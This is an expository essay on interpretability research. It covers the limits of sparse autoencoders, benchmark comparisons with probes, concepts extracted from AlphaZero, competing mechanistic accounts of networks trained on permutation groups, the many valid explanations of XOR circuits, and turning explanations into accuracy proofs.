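Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) argue in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* that there is no dictionary size at which an SAE finds the network's real units, even if small dictionaries are more consistent. They call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic (no unit divides into smaller ones).

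"Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis" tests completeness by comparing sparse autoencoders (SAEs) of different sizes on the same layer of GPT-2. Its method, "stitching", inserts a latent from a larger SAE into a smaller one. If the latent contains new information, the reconstruction improves. If the smaller SAE already had that information, the stitched SAE counts it twice and the reconstruction gets worse. Latents with a similarity below 0.7 to every latent in the smaller SAE tended to improve the reconstruction. By this threshold, 657 of the 1,536 latents in one SAE were new relative to an SAE half the size. One of them responded to the phrase "make sure", and the smaller SAE had no similar latent.

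A larger dictionary adds missing features, but training also encourages it to merge separate features. Leask and colleagues give the example of a network that represents three colours and three shapes. A small SAE can use six latents, one for each colour and one for each shape, so a blue square activates two of them. A larger SAE can use nine latents, one for each combination, so a blue square activates only one. Training favours the nine combinations because it rewards using few latents at a time, even though the network stores colour and shape separately.

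To look for such combinations, the researchers trained a second SAE, a meta-SAE, on the decoder directions of a GPT-2 SAE with 49,152 latents. The meta-SAE had 2,304 latents and used about four of them to describe each direction. It split a latent for Albert Einstein into pieces that included scientists, famous people, Germany and words starting with a capital E. The researchers then showed a language model the labels of one latent's pieces and asked which of five latents they came from. The model answered correctly 73% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing.

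The pieces also resembled the latents of a smaller SAE trained directly on GPT-2. But the meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variation in the directions. The rest of the Einstein latent may well be specific to Einstein, so the latent may be more than its pieces. Leask and colleagues do rule out getting a canonical set simply by training a larger SAE in the usual way. They are unsure whether canonical units exist, and recommend choosing the SAE size that works best for the task.

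Peng and colleagues, who proposed the theory of atomic features in 2026, think that such units may exist and that many SAEs have been too constrained to find them. In their example, an SAE has a limited number of latents for a parent concept, pets, and its two children, dogs and cats. With one latent, it learns a general pet latent. With two, the general latent disappears and the SAE learns "pet and dog" and "pet and cat", mixed latents that they call molecules. With three, it can learn pet, dog and cat separately. On this account, the Einstein latent could be a molecule that a larger SAE would split, provided that the larger SAE could also activate more latents at once.

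The theory therefore predicts that a broad latent that disappears as the dictionary grows will eventually come back. The researchers tested this on their two embedding models, using hierarchies of places, species, and the opening letters of words. For each concept, they picked the latent that detected it best and scored it on new examples. Average scores at every level of the hierarchies were highest in SAEs with about 65,000 or 131,000 latents. The score for words starting with "a" fell as the dictionary grew, then rose again. This dip disappeared when the smaller SAEs could use as many latents at once as the largest.

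The result may explain part of what Leask and colleagues saw, because their GPT-2 SAEs used roughly 40 latents per token at every size. But in seed experiments, Paulo and Belrose, and separately Gerasimov and colleagues, found that TopK SAEs became less consistent across seeds when they could use more latents at once. So allowing more latents per token might separate the molecules but still produce different units in each training run.

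Peng and colleagues suggest testing their predictions next on the residual streams of language models, where most of the evidence against canonical units comes from. Varying the seed in the same experiment would help. Under the theory, the fraction of latents shared across seeds can fall as SAEs grow, but the number of shared latents should keep rising, and mixed latents should split. If neither happens, it would be hard to argue that larger SAEs are approaching the network's own units.

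### Latents in a random network

A sensible label isn't evidence that a network learned the feature. Heap, Lawson and colleagues trained SAEs on Pythia models whose weights they had randomised in several ways (*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, 2025). In many settings, the labels and reconstructions scored about as well as those for trained models.

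SAEs, like alignment maps, can fit untrained networks. Even random weights give different words different activations, so an SAE can find latents that respond to particular words or parts of words. The labels correctly describe patterns in the text, but they don't show that the network learned those patterns in training or uses them. Heap and colleagues recommend running the same SAE on a random network as a routine control, and measuring how abstract the latents are.

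Consistency between seeds seems to distinguish trained networks from random ones. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a random GPT-2, the labels could still score highly, but the stable latents, those that recur across seeds, mostly disappeared. Recurrence across seeds in the trained network is therefore better evidence that a latent reflects something learned than a good label is.

Even then, SAEs with the same type of encoder rest on the same assumptions, so they could agree because they all misdescribe the network in the same way. As with a probe, researchers still need an intervention to show that the network uses the direction.

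### When the concept is known in advance

The case against SAEs as practical tools rests mainly on comparisons from 2025. These tested whether an SAE helped researchers detect or control a concept they had chosen in advance.

Kantamneni and colleagues collected 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a name belongs to a basketball player or whether a tweet is happy. They trained some classifiers on the activations of Gemma 2 9B and others on the SAE latents for the same activations. They also tested scarce data, unbalanced classes and wrong labels, where one might expect a dictionary of clean concepts to help. The SAE classifiers did better on some datasets but had no consistent advantage in any of these settings.

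The *AxBench* benchmark (2025) tests detection and steering on 500 concepts. Steering means changing a model's activations so that its output contains a concept. In the detection test, methods had to distinguish texts that a language model had written with and without each concept. Four simpler methods did better than the SAE, including a linear classifier on the activations of Gemma 2 2B and asking a language model whether the concept was present. In the steering test, the task might be to answer "where should I visit today?" in a way that brings in the Golden Gate Bridge. The SAE method strengthened the latent that best predicted the concept, and a language model judged whether the response was fluent, relevant and about the concept. Asking for the concept in the prompt worked better than strengthening the latent, and so did fine-tuning the model on examples.

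In 2024, others had already reported poor results from using SAEs to remove dangerous biological knowledge from a model. After the two large comparisons, Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team announced that it would give SAE research lower priority.

There are good reasons to expect these results. An SAE computes its latents from the activation, so they can't contain any information about the concept that the activation lacks, and they usually lose some. A classifier trained on the activation therefore has at least as much information as one trained on the latents. Prompting is a strong alternative to steering because developers have trained language models extensively to follow instructions, including easy ones such as "mention the Golden Gate Bridge".

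Later work has somewhat changed the steering result. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) chose and labelled latents with a supervised procedure and came close to the benchmark's results for LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains only a few small extra matrices. They describe this as a partial rebuttal. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov had also argued in 2025 that SAEs steer well if researchers select the right latents. The original test seems to have failed partly because it chose the wrong latents, not because the dictionary lacked good ones. But using supervision to choose latents gives up part of what made SAEs attractive.

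Steering with randomly chosen latents works badly. Jedryszek and Crook steered Pythia with each of 300 latents from an ordinary SAE, and the output moved towards the latent's label in only 6.3% of trials. Their weight penalty raised this to 13.0%, but that figure excludes 115 of the 300 latents from the penalised SAE because they had no valid label. Counting those as failures lowers the rate to 8.0%. Most labels in either SAE would have misled anyone using them to steer the model.

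### When nobody knows what to look for

Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that these comparisons test SAEs on the wrong task, because the researcher supplies the concept in every one. They think SAEs are more useful for finding concepts the researcher hasn't specified, since an SAE can list thousands of candidates, which a probe can't do.

They call a concept unknown when people don't know that it answers the question, even if the concept itself is familiar. For example, everyone understands surprise, but an editor may not know that surprising headlines get more clicks.

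Their main evidence comes from a method for generating hypotheses about a collection of texts. Suppose a researcher has thousands of headlines and the number of clicks for each. She turns the headlines into vectors with an embedding model, trains an SAE on the vectors, picks the latents that best predict the clicks, and has a language model label them. Each label becomes a hypothesis, such as "headlines that ask a direct question get more clicks". On headlines and on speeches in the US Congress, the method produced more statistically significant hypotheses than asking a language model for ideas, using topic models, or selecting directly from the embedding's dimensions. Human raters also found its hypotheses more helpful.

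The same five researchers developed this method, so independent tests would be welcome. But many of the earlier doubts are less serious here because a hypothesis, once put into words, can be tested without the SAE. The researcher marks which headlines fit the description and checks whether they got more clicks. If the latent was unreliable or wouldn't recur with another seed, she may have missed other hypotheses, but that doesn't affect whether the one she tested is true.

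One group used SAEs in a similar way to compare two versions of the language model OLMo 2, and found that the 13-billion-parameter version handles archaic spellings in historical texts, such as "wood" for "would", better than the 7-billion version. Movva and others searched a dataset of human preferences, of the kind developers use to train chatbots, for features of the preferred responses. They found that people often preferred toxic responses and often rejected responses that emphasised environmental sustainability. Someone auditing the dataset might have thought to check for toxicity, but probably not for sustainability.

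Such studies explain texts, but Peng and colleagues also cite work at Anthropic that explains a network's own computation. A model wrote a couplet whose first line was "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" and whose second line ended with "rabbit". Before it began the second line, latents for "rabbit" and for words that rhyme with "it" were active. This suggested that the model chooses the rhyme before it writes the line, and interventions supported the idea. Because this claim is about the network, the latents' relation to the network matters a great deal. If the "rabbit" latent had been just one seed's way of dividing up a general animal region, the researchers would have had much less reason to say that the model had planned that word.

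Peng and colleagues accept that their argument changes little for researchers who care mostly about known concepts. A company that wants to make its model less sycophantic, for example, already knows which concept it is interested in. They also acknowledge that SAEs have recently done better on known concepts, so the distinction isn't strict. It is also consistent with a sensible way of using both methods, in which a researcher finds a concept with an SAE, then collects labelled examples of it and trains an ordinary probe.

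### Teaching grandmasters

A harder test of usefulness is whether people can learn something new from a network. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, tried this with AlphaZero, Google DeepMind's chess system, which learned by playing against itself, without human games. They too derived their units from the network's activations, though without an SAE.

AlphaZero combines a neural network with a search through possible continuations, which settles on one line of play and rejects others. Schut and colleagues assumed that some concept explains the choice, such as making the pieces more active. They recorded the network's activations along the chosen and rejected lines, then looked for a direction, with as few non-zero entries as possible, on which the chosen line scored at least as high as the rejected ones at every step. For concepts that the chosen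 line avoids, they reversed the comparison. As a check, they applied a simpler version of the method to concepts that people had already labelled. At one late layer, the directions put 99% of new comparisons in the right order for concepts describing which pieces were on the board, and 76% for concepts from the chess program Stockfish.

This produced many candidates, but many were familiar or were useful in only one position. The researchers had already limited the search to positions where two late versions of AlphaZero, 75 rating points apart, preferred different moves. They then used two filters.

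The first was whether another network could learn the concept. As the student, they used the most recent earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final version in under 20% of the positions that best illustrated the concept. They trained the student on some of these positions and tested it on the rest. For concepts that passed, the student improved considerably more than one trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This step removed 97.6% of the candidates.

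The second filter tested for novelty. The researchers recorded the network's activations for 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and the same number from top human games, then extracted the main directions from each set of activations. They kept a concept only if AlphaZero's directions always reconstructed it better than an equal number of human directions did. That removed another 27.1%, so fewer than 2% of the original candidates survived.

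Four leading grandmasters, including former world champions, then tried to find the right moves in positions that illustrated the concepts. All four did better after studying examples of AlphaZero's choices. In one position, most players would capture a pawn or piece with the rook on the kingside, but AlphaZero retreats its queen to regroup on the other side of the board. Schut and colleagues report that the concepts often combined familiar ideas in ways that go against the usual principles of chess, and that the players' comments showed they understood the plans.

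The study is some of the best evidence for construction because no list of human chess concepts would have led the researchers to these positions. It also didn't need to name the concepts, because the grandmasters learned them from examples, although Been Kim, one of the researchers, later joined Hewitt and Geirhos in arguing that people need new words for machine concepts.

The evidence is still limited. Four players are too few to estimate the size of the effect, and they may be unusually good at learning from examples. The study tested whether they found AlphaZero's moves, not whether they won more games. The novelty filter compares positions as AlphaZero represents them, so a concept could pass because it is rare in human games, even if grandmasters know it. The method can find only concepts that lie along a single direction.

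A follow-up, *Contrastive Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Planning of Chess-Playing Agents* (Poupart, 2024), shows how much depends on the filters and the players. Poupart trained SAEs to separate chosen from rejected lines in Leela Chess Zero, an open-source relative of AlphaZero. The latents he selected by hand as examples were for protecting pieces and for rook threats, both familiar to club players. A classifier that used all the latents barely separated the two kinds of line, with an F1 score of 0.58. He didn't test whether the latents could teach anyone anything.

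### A fair comparison

*AxBench* and the probing study start with concepts that someone has already chosen, so they don't test what an SAE does best, which is finding concepts. Hypothesis generation starts before the concepts are chosen, but a probe can't be used until someone supplies a list of them. A fair comparison would require both methods to find the concept as well as use it.

The organisers could train a network to have some unusual behaviour and tell neither side the cause. One side would write down candidate concepts, with a language model's help if they liked, and test them with probes and interventions. The other would train an SAE and look through its latents. Both would have the same number of labelled examples, the same computing power and the same hours of work, and both would submit a description in plain words. The organisers would then use the descriptions, without either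 side's probes or latents, to predict what the network does on new inputs and after new interventions, so neither side would get credit for a unit that fits only one dictionary.

The result would depend on the number of questions. Training an SAE takes a lot of compute, but researchers can reuse it, while a probe needs new labels for every concept. The template would therefore have the advantage on a single question, but might lose it to the SAE over a hundred questions about the same network.

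The choice of planted causes would also affect the result. If the organisers planted only things that people would think to check, such as flattery or a preference for long answers, the template side would probably win with less work. If they planted causes like the fishermen's fingers that a network used to recognise a fish, the template side might never think to look for them. A fair test needs both kinds in roughly the proportion found in real networks, but nobody knows that proportion.

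## Can one network have several correct descriptions?

Both teams in such a contest could also submit descriptions that predict the network's behaviour equally well but propose different mechanisms. The organisers would then have to decide whether one was wrong or both could be correct. Something similar happened when three research groups studied the same kind of small network, which learns to combine permutations, and published three different accounts of how it works. The task is purely mathematical and has few possible inputs, so the groups could check every one.

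### Adding on a circle

All three accounts build on earlier work on modular addition, in which the count starts again after a fixed number, so 9 + 5 = 2 on a 12-hour clock. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained small transformers on modular addition and worked out the algorithm the networks learned. The researchers wanted to explain grokking, in which a network memorises its training examples and only much later gets new ones right.

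The network places numbers on a circle and adds them by rotation. If the count restarts at 113, the number a gets the angle wa, where w is a multiple of 360°/113, and the embedding stores the cosine and sine of that angle. The attention and MLP layers then combine the values for a and b:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)

Finally, the network gives every possible answer c the score

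cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b))sin(wc),

which reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the correct sum.

On the 12-hour clock, w can be 30°, so 9 is at 270° and 5 is at 150°. Their cosines are 0 and −0.87, and their sines are −1 and 0.5. The formulas give the sum a cosine of 0.5 and a sine of 0.87. These are the coordinates of the point at 60°, or two o'clock. The answer 2 scores 1, its neighbours 1 and 3 score 0.87, and 8, opposite 2, scores −1.

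With 113 numbers, the correct answer's neighbours on the circle are so close to it that they score 0.998. The network therefore uses several values of w, called frequencies. Each frequency has different near misses, and only the correct answer scores 1 at every frequency. According to *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), the transformers used three to eight frequencies. Nanda and colleagues confirmed the algorithm by examining the weights and activations and by deleting particular frequencies.

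In 2023, Ziqian Zhong and colleagues found other networks that learn modular addition differently, in effect by adding the two points as vectors. The sum lies at the angle halfway between the points, and doubling that angle gives the angle of a + b. But points on opposite sides of the circle cancel out, and the network then has to rely on its other frequencies.

A single network can also look very different depending on the mathematics researchers use to describe it. Earlier researchers found that networks that multiply modulo a prime seemed to need every frequency, which suggested a messier algorithm. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) attributes this to their use of a Fourier transform designed for addition. With the version designed for multiplication, only a few frequencies matter, and the network multiplies by adding exponents. Modulo 7, for instance, 2 is 3² and 4 is 3⁴, so 2 × 4 is 3⁶,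 which equals 1. Both transforms describe the same weights, but the algorithm is easy to see only with the version designed for multiplication.

### Multiplying permutations

A permutation is a rearrangement, and five items have 120 of them. To multiply two permutations, we do one and then the other. The order matters. If we swap positions 1 and 2 and then positions 2 and 3, item 1 moves to position 3, but if we do the swaps in the opposite order, it moves to position 2.

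The 120 permutations form a group called S5. In a group, combining any two members gives a member of the group, one member (the identity) changes nothing, every member has an inverse that undoes it, and combining three members in order gives the same result whichever adjacent pair is combined first. The numbers 0 to 112 also form a group under addition modulo 113, so modular addition is the same kind of task.

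The networks in the dispute take two permutations and have to identify their product. There are 120 permutations, so there are only 14,400 possible input pairs. The networks have a single hidden layer, typically with 128 neurons. Each neuron has one number for each possible first permutation and another for each possible second permutation. It adds the two numbers for its inputs, sets the total to zero if it is negative, and passes the result to the 120 possible answers with a separate weight for each.

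### The matrix account

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, started from the circle. Every rotation has a 2 × 2 matrix, and multiplying two of these matrices adds their angles. More generally, a representation of a group assigns a matrix to each member, so that multiplying matrices matches combining members. This gave the three researchers an algorithm for any finite group:

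1. Look up the matrices for the inputs a and b.
2. Multiply them to get the matrix for the product ab.
3. For each possible answer c, multiply the result by the matrix for the inverse of c and add up the entries on the diagonal.

The sum of the diagonal entries is called the trace. It is largest for the identity, so the correct answer, which undoes ab exactly, gets the highest score.

The simplest matrices for S5 have five rows and five columns, with a single 1 in each column to show where an item goes. The trace of each matrix is the number of items that stay in place. All of the matrices leave the vector (1, 1, 1, 1, 1) unchanged, and removing this direction leaves 4 × 4 matrices that form the standard representation. This representation is irreducible, meaning it can't be split into smaller ones. Another irreducible representation, the sign representation, is 1 if the permutation takes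 an even number of swaps and −1 if odd.

Chughtai and colleagues found these two representations, the standard and the sign, throughout a network trained on S5. The traces of these representations explained 84.8% of the variation in the scores for the 120 answers. Of the 128 neurons, 119 belonged to the standard representation, seven belonged to the sign representation, and two were never active. The researchers recovered the 4 × 4 matrix for ab almost perfectly from the activations. When they deleted the directions that carried this matrix, the loss rose from almost zero to 7.55, compared with 4.79 for random guessing.

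They also trained networks on six other groups and found the same algorithm, although the networks used different representations depending on the random seed. They did not fully explain the second step. A neuron in these networks adds two numbers and sets negative totals to zero, and it isn't obvious how a layer of such neurons could multiply matrices.

### The coset account

In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2024) repeated the experiment and reached a different conclusion. They first looked at the neurons' values and found that one neuron had only a few distinct values across all 120 permutations. The permutations that shared a value formed a coset.

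The 24 permutations in S5 that leave item 1 in position 1 form a smaller group inside S5, called a subgroup. If we follow each of them with a swap of positions 1 and 5, we get a coset of this subgroup, made up of the 24 permutations that move item 1 to position 5. The subgroup has five cosets, one for each position where item 1 can end up.

S5 has only 156 subgroups, so the researchers could try all of them on every neuron. Across 128 networks trained on S5 and 100 trained on S6 (the permutations of six items), more than 99% of neurons had values that varied less within the cosets of some subgroup than overall. For the vast majority, the values within each coset were practically identical.

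Suppose a neuron checks whether item 1 ends up in position 5 after two permutations, by adding one number for each permutation. The first number depends on where the first permutation moves item 1, and is 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4 for positions 1 to 5 respectively. The second depends on which position the second permutation moves to position 5, and is −4, −2, 0, 2 and 4 for positions 1 to 5. If the first permutation moves item 1 to position 2 and the second moves the item in position 2 to position 5, the numbers are 2 and −2, which cancel. If the second moves the item in position 4 to position 5 instead, both numbers are 2 and the neuron is active. This means item 1 isn't in position 5, and the neuron lowers the scores of the answers that put it there.

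A negative total also rules out those answers, but the neuron sets it to zero, so the network needs other neurons to cover these cases. The 25 combinations of an item and a position are together enough to identify any permutation. According to Stander and colleagues, the network finds the product this way rather than by multiplying matrices, except in the trivial case of the sign representation, where the matrices are single numbers.

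The example also shows why the same network could appear to multiply matrices. Each entry of a 5 × 5 permutation matrix records whether a certain item goes to a certain position, which is what these neurons detect. A researcher can therefore recover the matrix for ab from them even if the network never multiplied the matrices for a and b. The trace for an answer c counts the items that ab and c send to the same position, which equals the number of these cosets that contain both ab and c. Stander and colleagues prove a similar connection for other subgroups.

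They then tested their account with interventions. Reversing the sign of the numbers for one input reduced accuracy to 0%, while reversing it for both inputs left accuracy at 100%, as expected if what matters is whether the numbers cancel. They also replaced the neurons' function with the absolute value, so negative totals counted too, and the loss fell further. They saw this as evidence for their account, since the matrix account doesn't predict it.

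### Vectors that the matrices permute

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks*, examined the same kind of network and found a structure that accounts for both observations: a small set of vectors that the matrices of a representation permute. For the standard representation of S5, these are five evenly spaced vectors in four dimensions. The case of four items is easier to picture, because the vectors are the corners of a tetrahedron, which each permutation turns or reflects onto itself. The researchers extracted such a tetrahedron from the weights of a network trained on permutations of four items.

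If y is the first permutation, x the second and ρ the representation, then a neuron's activation is

ReLU[bᵀρ(x)a − aᵀρ(y)b′],

where b and b′ are two of the vectors (possibly the same one) and a is a fixed direction. The second term applies the matrix for y to b′ and measures how far the result extends along a.

These numbers come from the matrices of a representation, as Chughtai and colleagues found. But the matrix for y always turns b′ into one of the five vectors, so only five numbers are possible, and all permutations in a coset have the same number. In the earlier example, the five vectors extend 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4 along a. Wu and colleagues prove that any list of numbers with both older properties must have this form.

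They also found that every neuron in the circuit uses the same direction a, that each of the 25 pairs of vectors has a neuron, and that the neuron's weight for an answer z is −bᵀρ(z)b′. For the standard representation, this is enough to show that the correct answer gets the highest score, without the network having to multiply two matrices. For any candidate answer, each of the five items has two positions: the one to which the first permutation moves it, and the one from which the second would have to take it to match the candidate. If the candidate is correct, the two positions are the same for every item, and none of the neurons that would lower its score are active. If it is wrong, the list of first positions and the list of second positions contain the same five positions in different orders. As long as the positions have different numbers, at least one item's mismatch must then have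 the sign that activates a neuron, and that neuron lowers the candidate's score.

The account also explains why networks learn some representations more often than others. Chughtai and colleagues had expected networks to learn representations with smaller matrices more often, but networks learned the standard representation much more often than another with matrices of the same size. The smallest set of vectors has five members for the standard representation and ten for the other, so complete circuits need 25 and 100 neurons. Across all the representations of S5, the size of this set is a better predictor than matrix size of how often networks learn each one. The representation with the largest set, which has 20 vectors, would need 400 neurons, and none of the 50 networks that Chughtai and colleagues trained on S5 learned it.

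| Account | Taken from known mathematics | Constructed from the network | Left unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chughtai and colleagues | Representations, traces and the method for adding on a circle | Which representations a network uses, and which neurons belong to each | How the neurons multiply matrices |
| Stander and colleagues | Subgroups and cosets | The subgroup for each neuron, and the way its numbers cancel | Why the neurons have these numbers, and why each belongs to a single representation |
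| Wu and colleagues | Representations, and the vectors they permute | The shared direction, and the pairing of vectors across neurons | Networks in which the direction varies or pairs are missing |

The matrix account is closest to a template, because Chughtai's group generalised an existing algorithm and then looked for it. Stander's group started from the neurons, but could describe what they saw only because mathematicians had already catalogued the subgroups. Wu's group started from the representations that Chughtai's group had identified, guessed one relation between the weights by analogy with modular addition, and found the vectors by clustering what remained.

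### Turning an explanation into a proof

Wu and colleagues' account explained more, but they also wanted a test that didn't depend on anyone's judgement. They used a method that Jason Gross and colleagues developed in 2024, which turns an explanation into a proof of the network's accuracy. Anyone can measure the accuracy exactly by trying all 14,400 pairs, but someone who understands the network should be able to prove with less work that the accuracy is high.

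A program called a verifier takes the network's weights and the explanation, and builds an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly. For each input pair, it calculates the margin between the idealised network's score for the correct answer and its highest score for a wrong one. It then calculates an upper limit on how much smaller that margin could be in the real network. If the margin is 10 and the limit is 6, the real network must get that pair right. If the limit is 12, the verifier can't guarantee a correct answer. The share of pairs with a guarantee is a lower bound on the real network's accuracy.

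The bound holds even if the explanation is wrong, because the verifier always compares the idealised network with the real weights, but a bad explanation usually makes the bound low. A good explanation also saves time. The idealised network in the vector account has the same margin for every pair, so the verifier has to run it only once.

The researchers trained 100 networks on S5. The verifier took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.20 seconds for trying every pair, and guaranteed an accuracy of at least 95% for 45 of the networks. Its time doesn't include finding the vectors. The threefold speedup should grow for larger groups, because the verifier's number of steps increases with the square of the group's size rather than its cube.

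Wu and colleagues also built a verifier for the coset account, but its bound was 0% for every network, which is true of any network and therefore uninformative. The bound was still 0% for networks trained without a bias term, which Stander's group had not explained. They didn't build a verifier for the matrix account, which doesn't specify what the neurons do. The 0% bound doesn't refute the coset account, because translating an informal explanation into a verifier involves choices, and Wu and colleagues concede that some of theirs may have been too pessimistic.

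The bounds were mostly close to either 100% or zero. When the researchers inspected the networks, 45 of the 100 didn't fit their account. In some of these, the direction a varied between neurons. These networks had a higher loss and larger weights, so training may have stopped at a poor solution. In others, some pairs of vectors had no neuron, and the researchers suspect that the network approximates the full sum. Yet all 100 networks had the properties that Chughtai's and Stander's groups had reported, and practically all of them solved the task perfectly. Those properties therefore can't be a complete explanation, and nobody fully understands the 45 networks that didn't fit, even though they are tiny. For A5, the group of even permutations of five items, 78% of the networks didn't fit.

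Wu and colleagues also repeated Stander's interventions on networks that add modulo 53. Because 53 is prime, the group's only subgroups are the identity and the whole group, so these networks can't use the coset algorithm. The interventions still had the same effects. Reversing one sign reduced accuracy to 0%, reversing both left it above 99%, and replacing ReLU with the absolute value improved the loss. In the permutation networks, the loss improves because ReLU(t) equals half of t plus half of |t|, and the halves of t cancel out across the circuit, so switching to |t| roughly doubles the useful signal. The interventions could have refuted the coset account, but their success was weak evidence for it because other algorithms would produce the same results.

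### Thousands of perfect explanations

In the permutation networks, a more detailed account reconciled the first two accounts. Méloux and colleagues looked for cases where the usual tests would not favour one explanation over another. They trained very small networks on XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. A network with two hidden layers of three neurons each is small enough for researchers to enumerate every circuit.

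They searched one such network in both directions. Starting from the parts, they ran each possible circuit without the rest of the network and kept those that still computed XOR perfectly. They then looked for ways to interpret each neuron as a logic gate, such as AND or OR. Starting from algorithms, they took two ways of building XOR from simpler gates and searched for groups of neurons that matched the intermediate steps under every swap.

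| What they looked for | Number found in one network |
|---|---|
| Circuits that compute XOR perfectly | 85 |
| Consistent interpretations per circuit, on average | 535.8 |
| Interpretations of all circuits | 45,543 |
| Algorithms that passed every swap, out of two tested | 2 |
| Perfect locations for these algorithms | 159 |

So the circuit, its interpretation, the algorithm and its location were all ambiguous. The alignment maps only assigned groups of neurons to variables, whereas an unrestricted map could have made any algorithm fit.

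A neuron can have several interpretations because the researcher chooses which activations count as 1. In another of their networks, one neuron is most active when both inputs are 0, less active when one is 1, and least active when both are 1. With a cut-off of −0.003, it computes "not both", and with a cut-off of 0.321, it computes "neither". Both interpretations fit the rest of the circuit as long as the other neurons are reinterpreted to match.

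Some of the differences are slight. In that network, two interpretations of the same circuit differ only in the last gate, which is "not P" in one and "Q and not P" in the other. Q is always on when P is off, so the two gates always give the same answer on real inputs. The total of 45,543 therefore overstates the number of substantially different explanations. The problem remains, though, because even the two algorithms that Méloux and colleagues chose in advance both fitted perfectly.

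As the width of the network's hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 when the researchers started from circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 when they started from algorithms. No network had exactly one interpreted circuit, and fewer than 2% had exactly one perfect location. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, but using more than four gates brought no clear further reduction.

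XOR has only four basic inputs, and a harder task might rule out more explanations. Méloux and colleagues partially tested this by training a larger network to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones. They couldn't enumerate all its circuits, but they found 3,209 that worked in its last few layers alone. They accept that large language models might behave differently, but think anyone who expects the problem to disappear has to show why.

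### Choosing between explanations

One reply is that an explanation doesn't have to be unique and can be good enough if it lets researchers predict or control the network. Zhengxuan Wu's group used this argument as part of its defense of distributed alignment search during the dispute over interpretability illusions. Philosophers who defend explanatory pluralism add that several explanations can be correct because they answer different questions or simplify the world in different ways. For instance, the trace formula describes the scores in a permutation network well, even though the network doesn't multiply matrices to get them. Researchers who only want to know whether two networks work alike can compare their activations without identifying an algorithm.

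This reply fits the permutation networks better than the XOR ones. Méloux and colleagues fixed the question and the type of explanation before counting, so their explanations compete. In physics, the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of classical mechanics describe the world in different terms but make the same predictions, and physicists use whichever is more convenient. An interpretability researcher can often do the same. Any of the 85 circuits will do for predicting a network's output, but if she wants to disable a behaviour, she can't assume that breaking one circuit is enough, because another may still produce it.

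Researchers who want a single explanation can require it to meet more criteria. Simplicity didn't single out one explanation in the XOR experiments, and Méloux and colleagues doubt that one additional neuron is a good reason to reject a completely different account. They find it more promising to apply causal abstraction more strictly, so that researchers have to explain every part of the network or show that the parts they leave out don't matter. They also like the proposal by Vilas and colleagues to test each explanation against many independent criteria. For example, the vector account of the permutation networks predicted which representations networks learn most often, although it wasn't designed to explain that.

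Even so, there may be no set of criteria that always leaves only one explanation. Méloux and colleagues point out that many questions about a network's circuits are computationally hard, and that methods for identifying causes from data often rely on assumptions that may be unrealistic.

Requiring a proof is even stricter. It penalises vague explanations, because a verifier needs to know what every neuron does, and it shows researchers which networks they don't understand. But two different explanations could both lead to short proofs, so a short proof doesn't show that an explanation is the only correct one. Requiring a proof also wouldn't help much with XOR, because checking all four inputs is already so quick that an explanation would save almost no work.

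Nobody can test a language model on every possible text, so a proof that didn't require this would be extremely valuable. But the permutation proofs depend on an exact definition of the right answer and on a symmetry that makes all inputs equivalent, and ordinary text has neither. Wu and colleagues also tried to prove limits on their networks' loss, which reflects confidence as well as accuracy, but they couldn't get a meaningful limit even with only 14,400 possible inputs.
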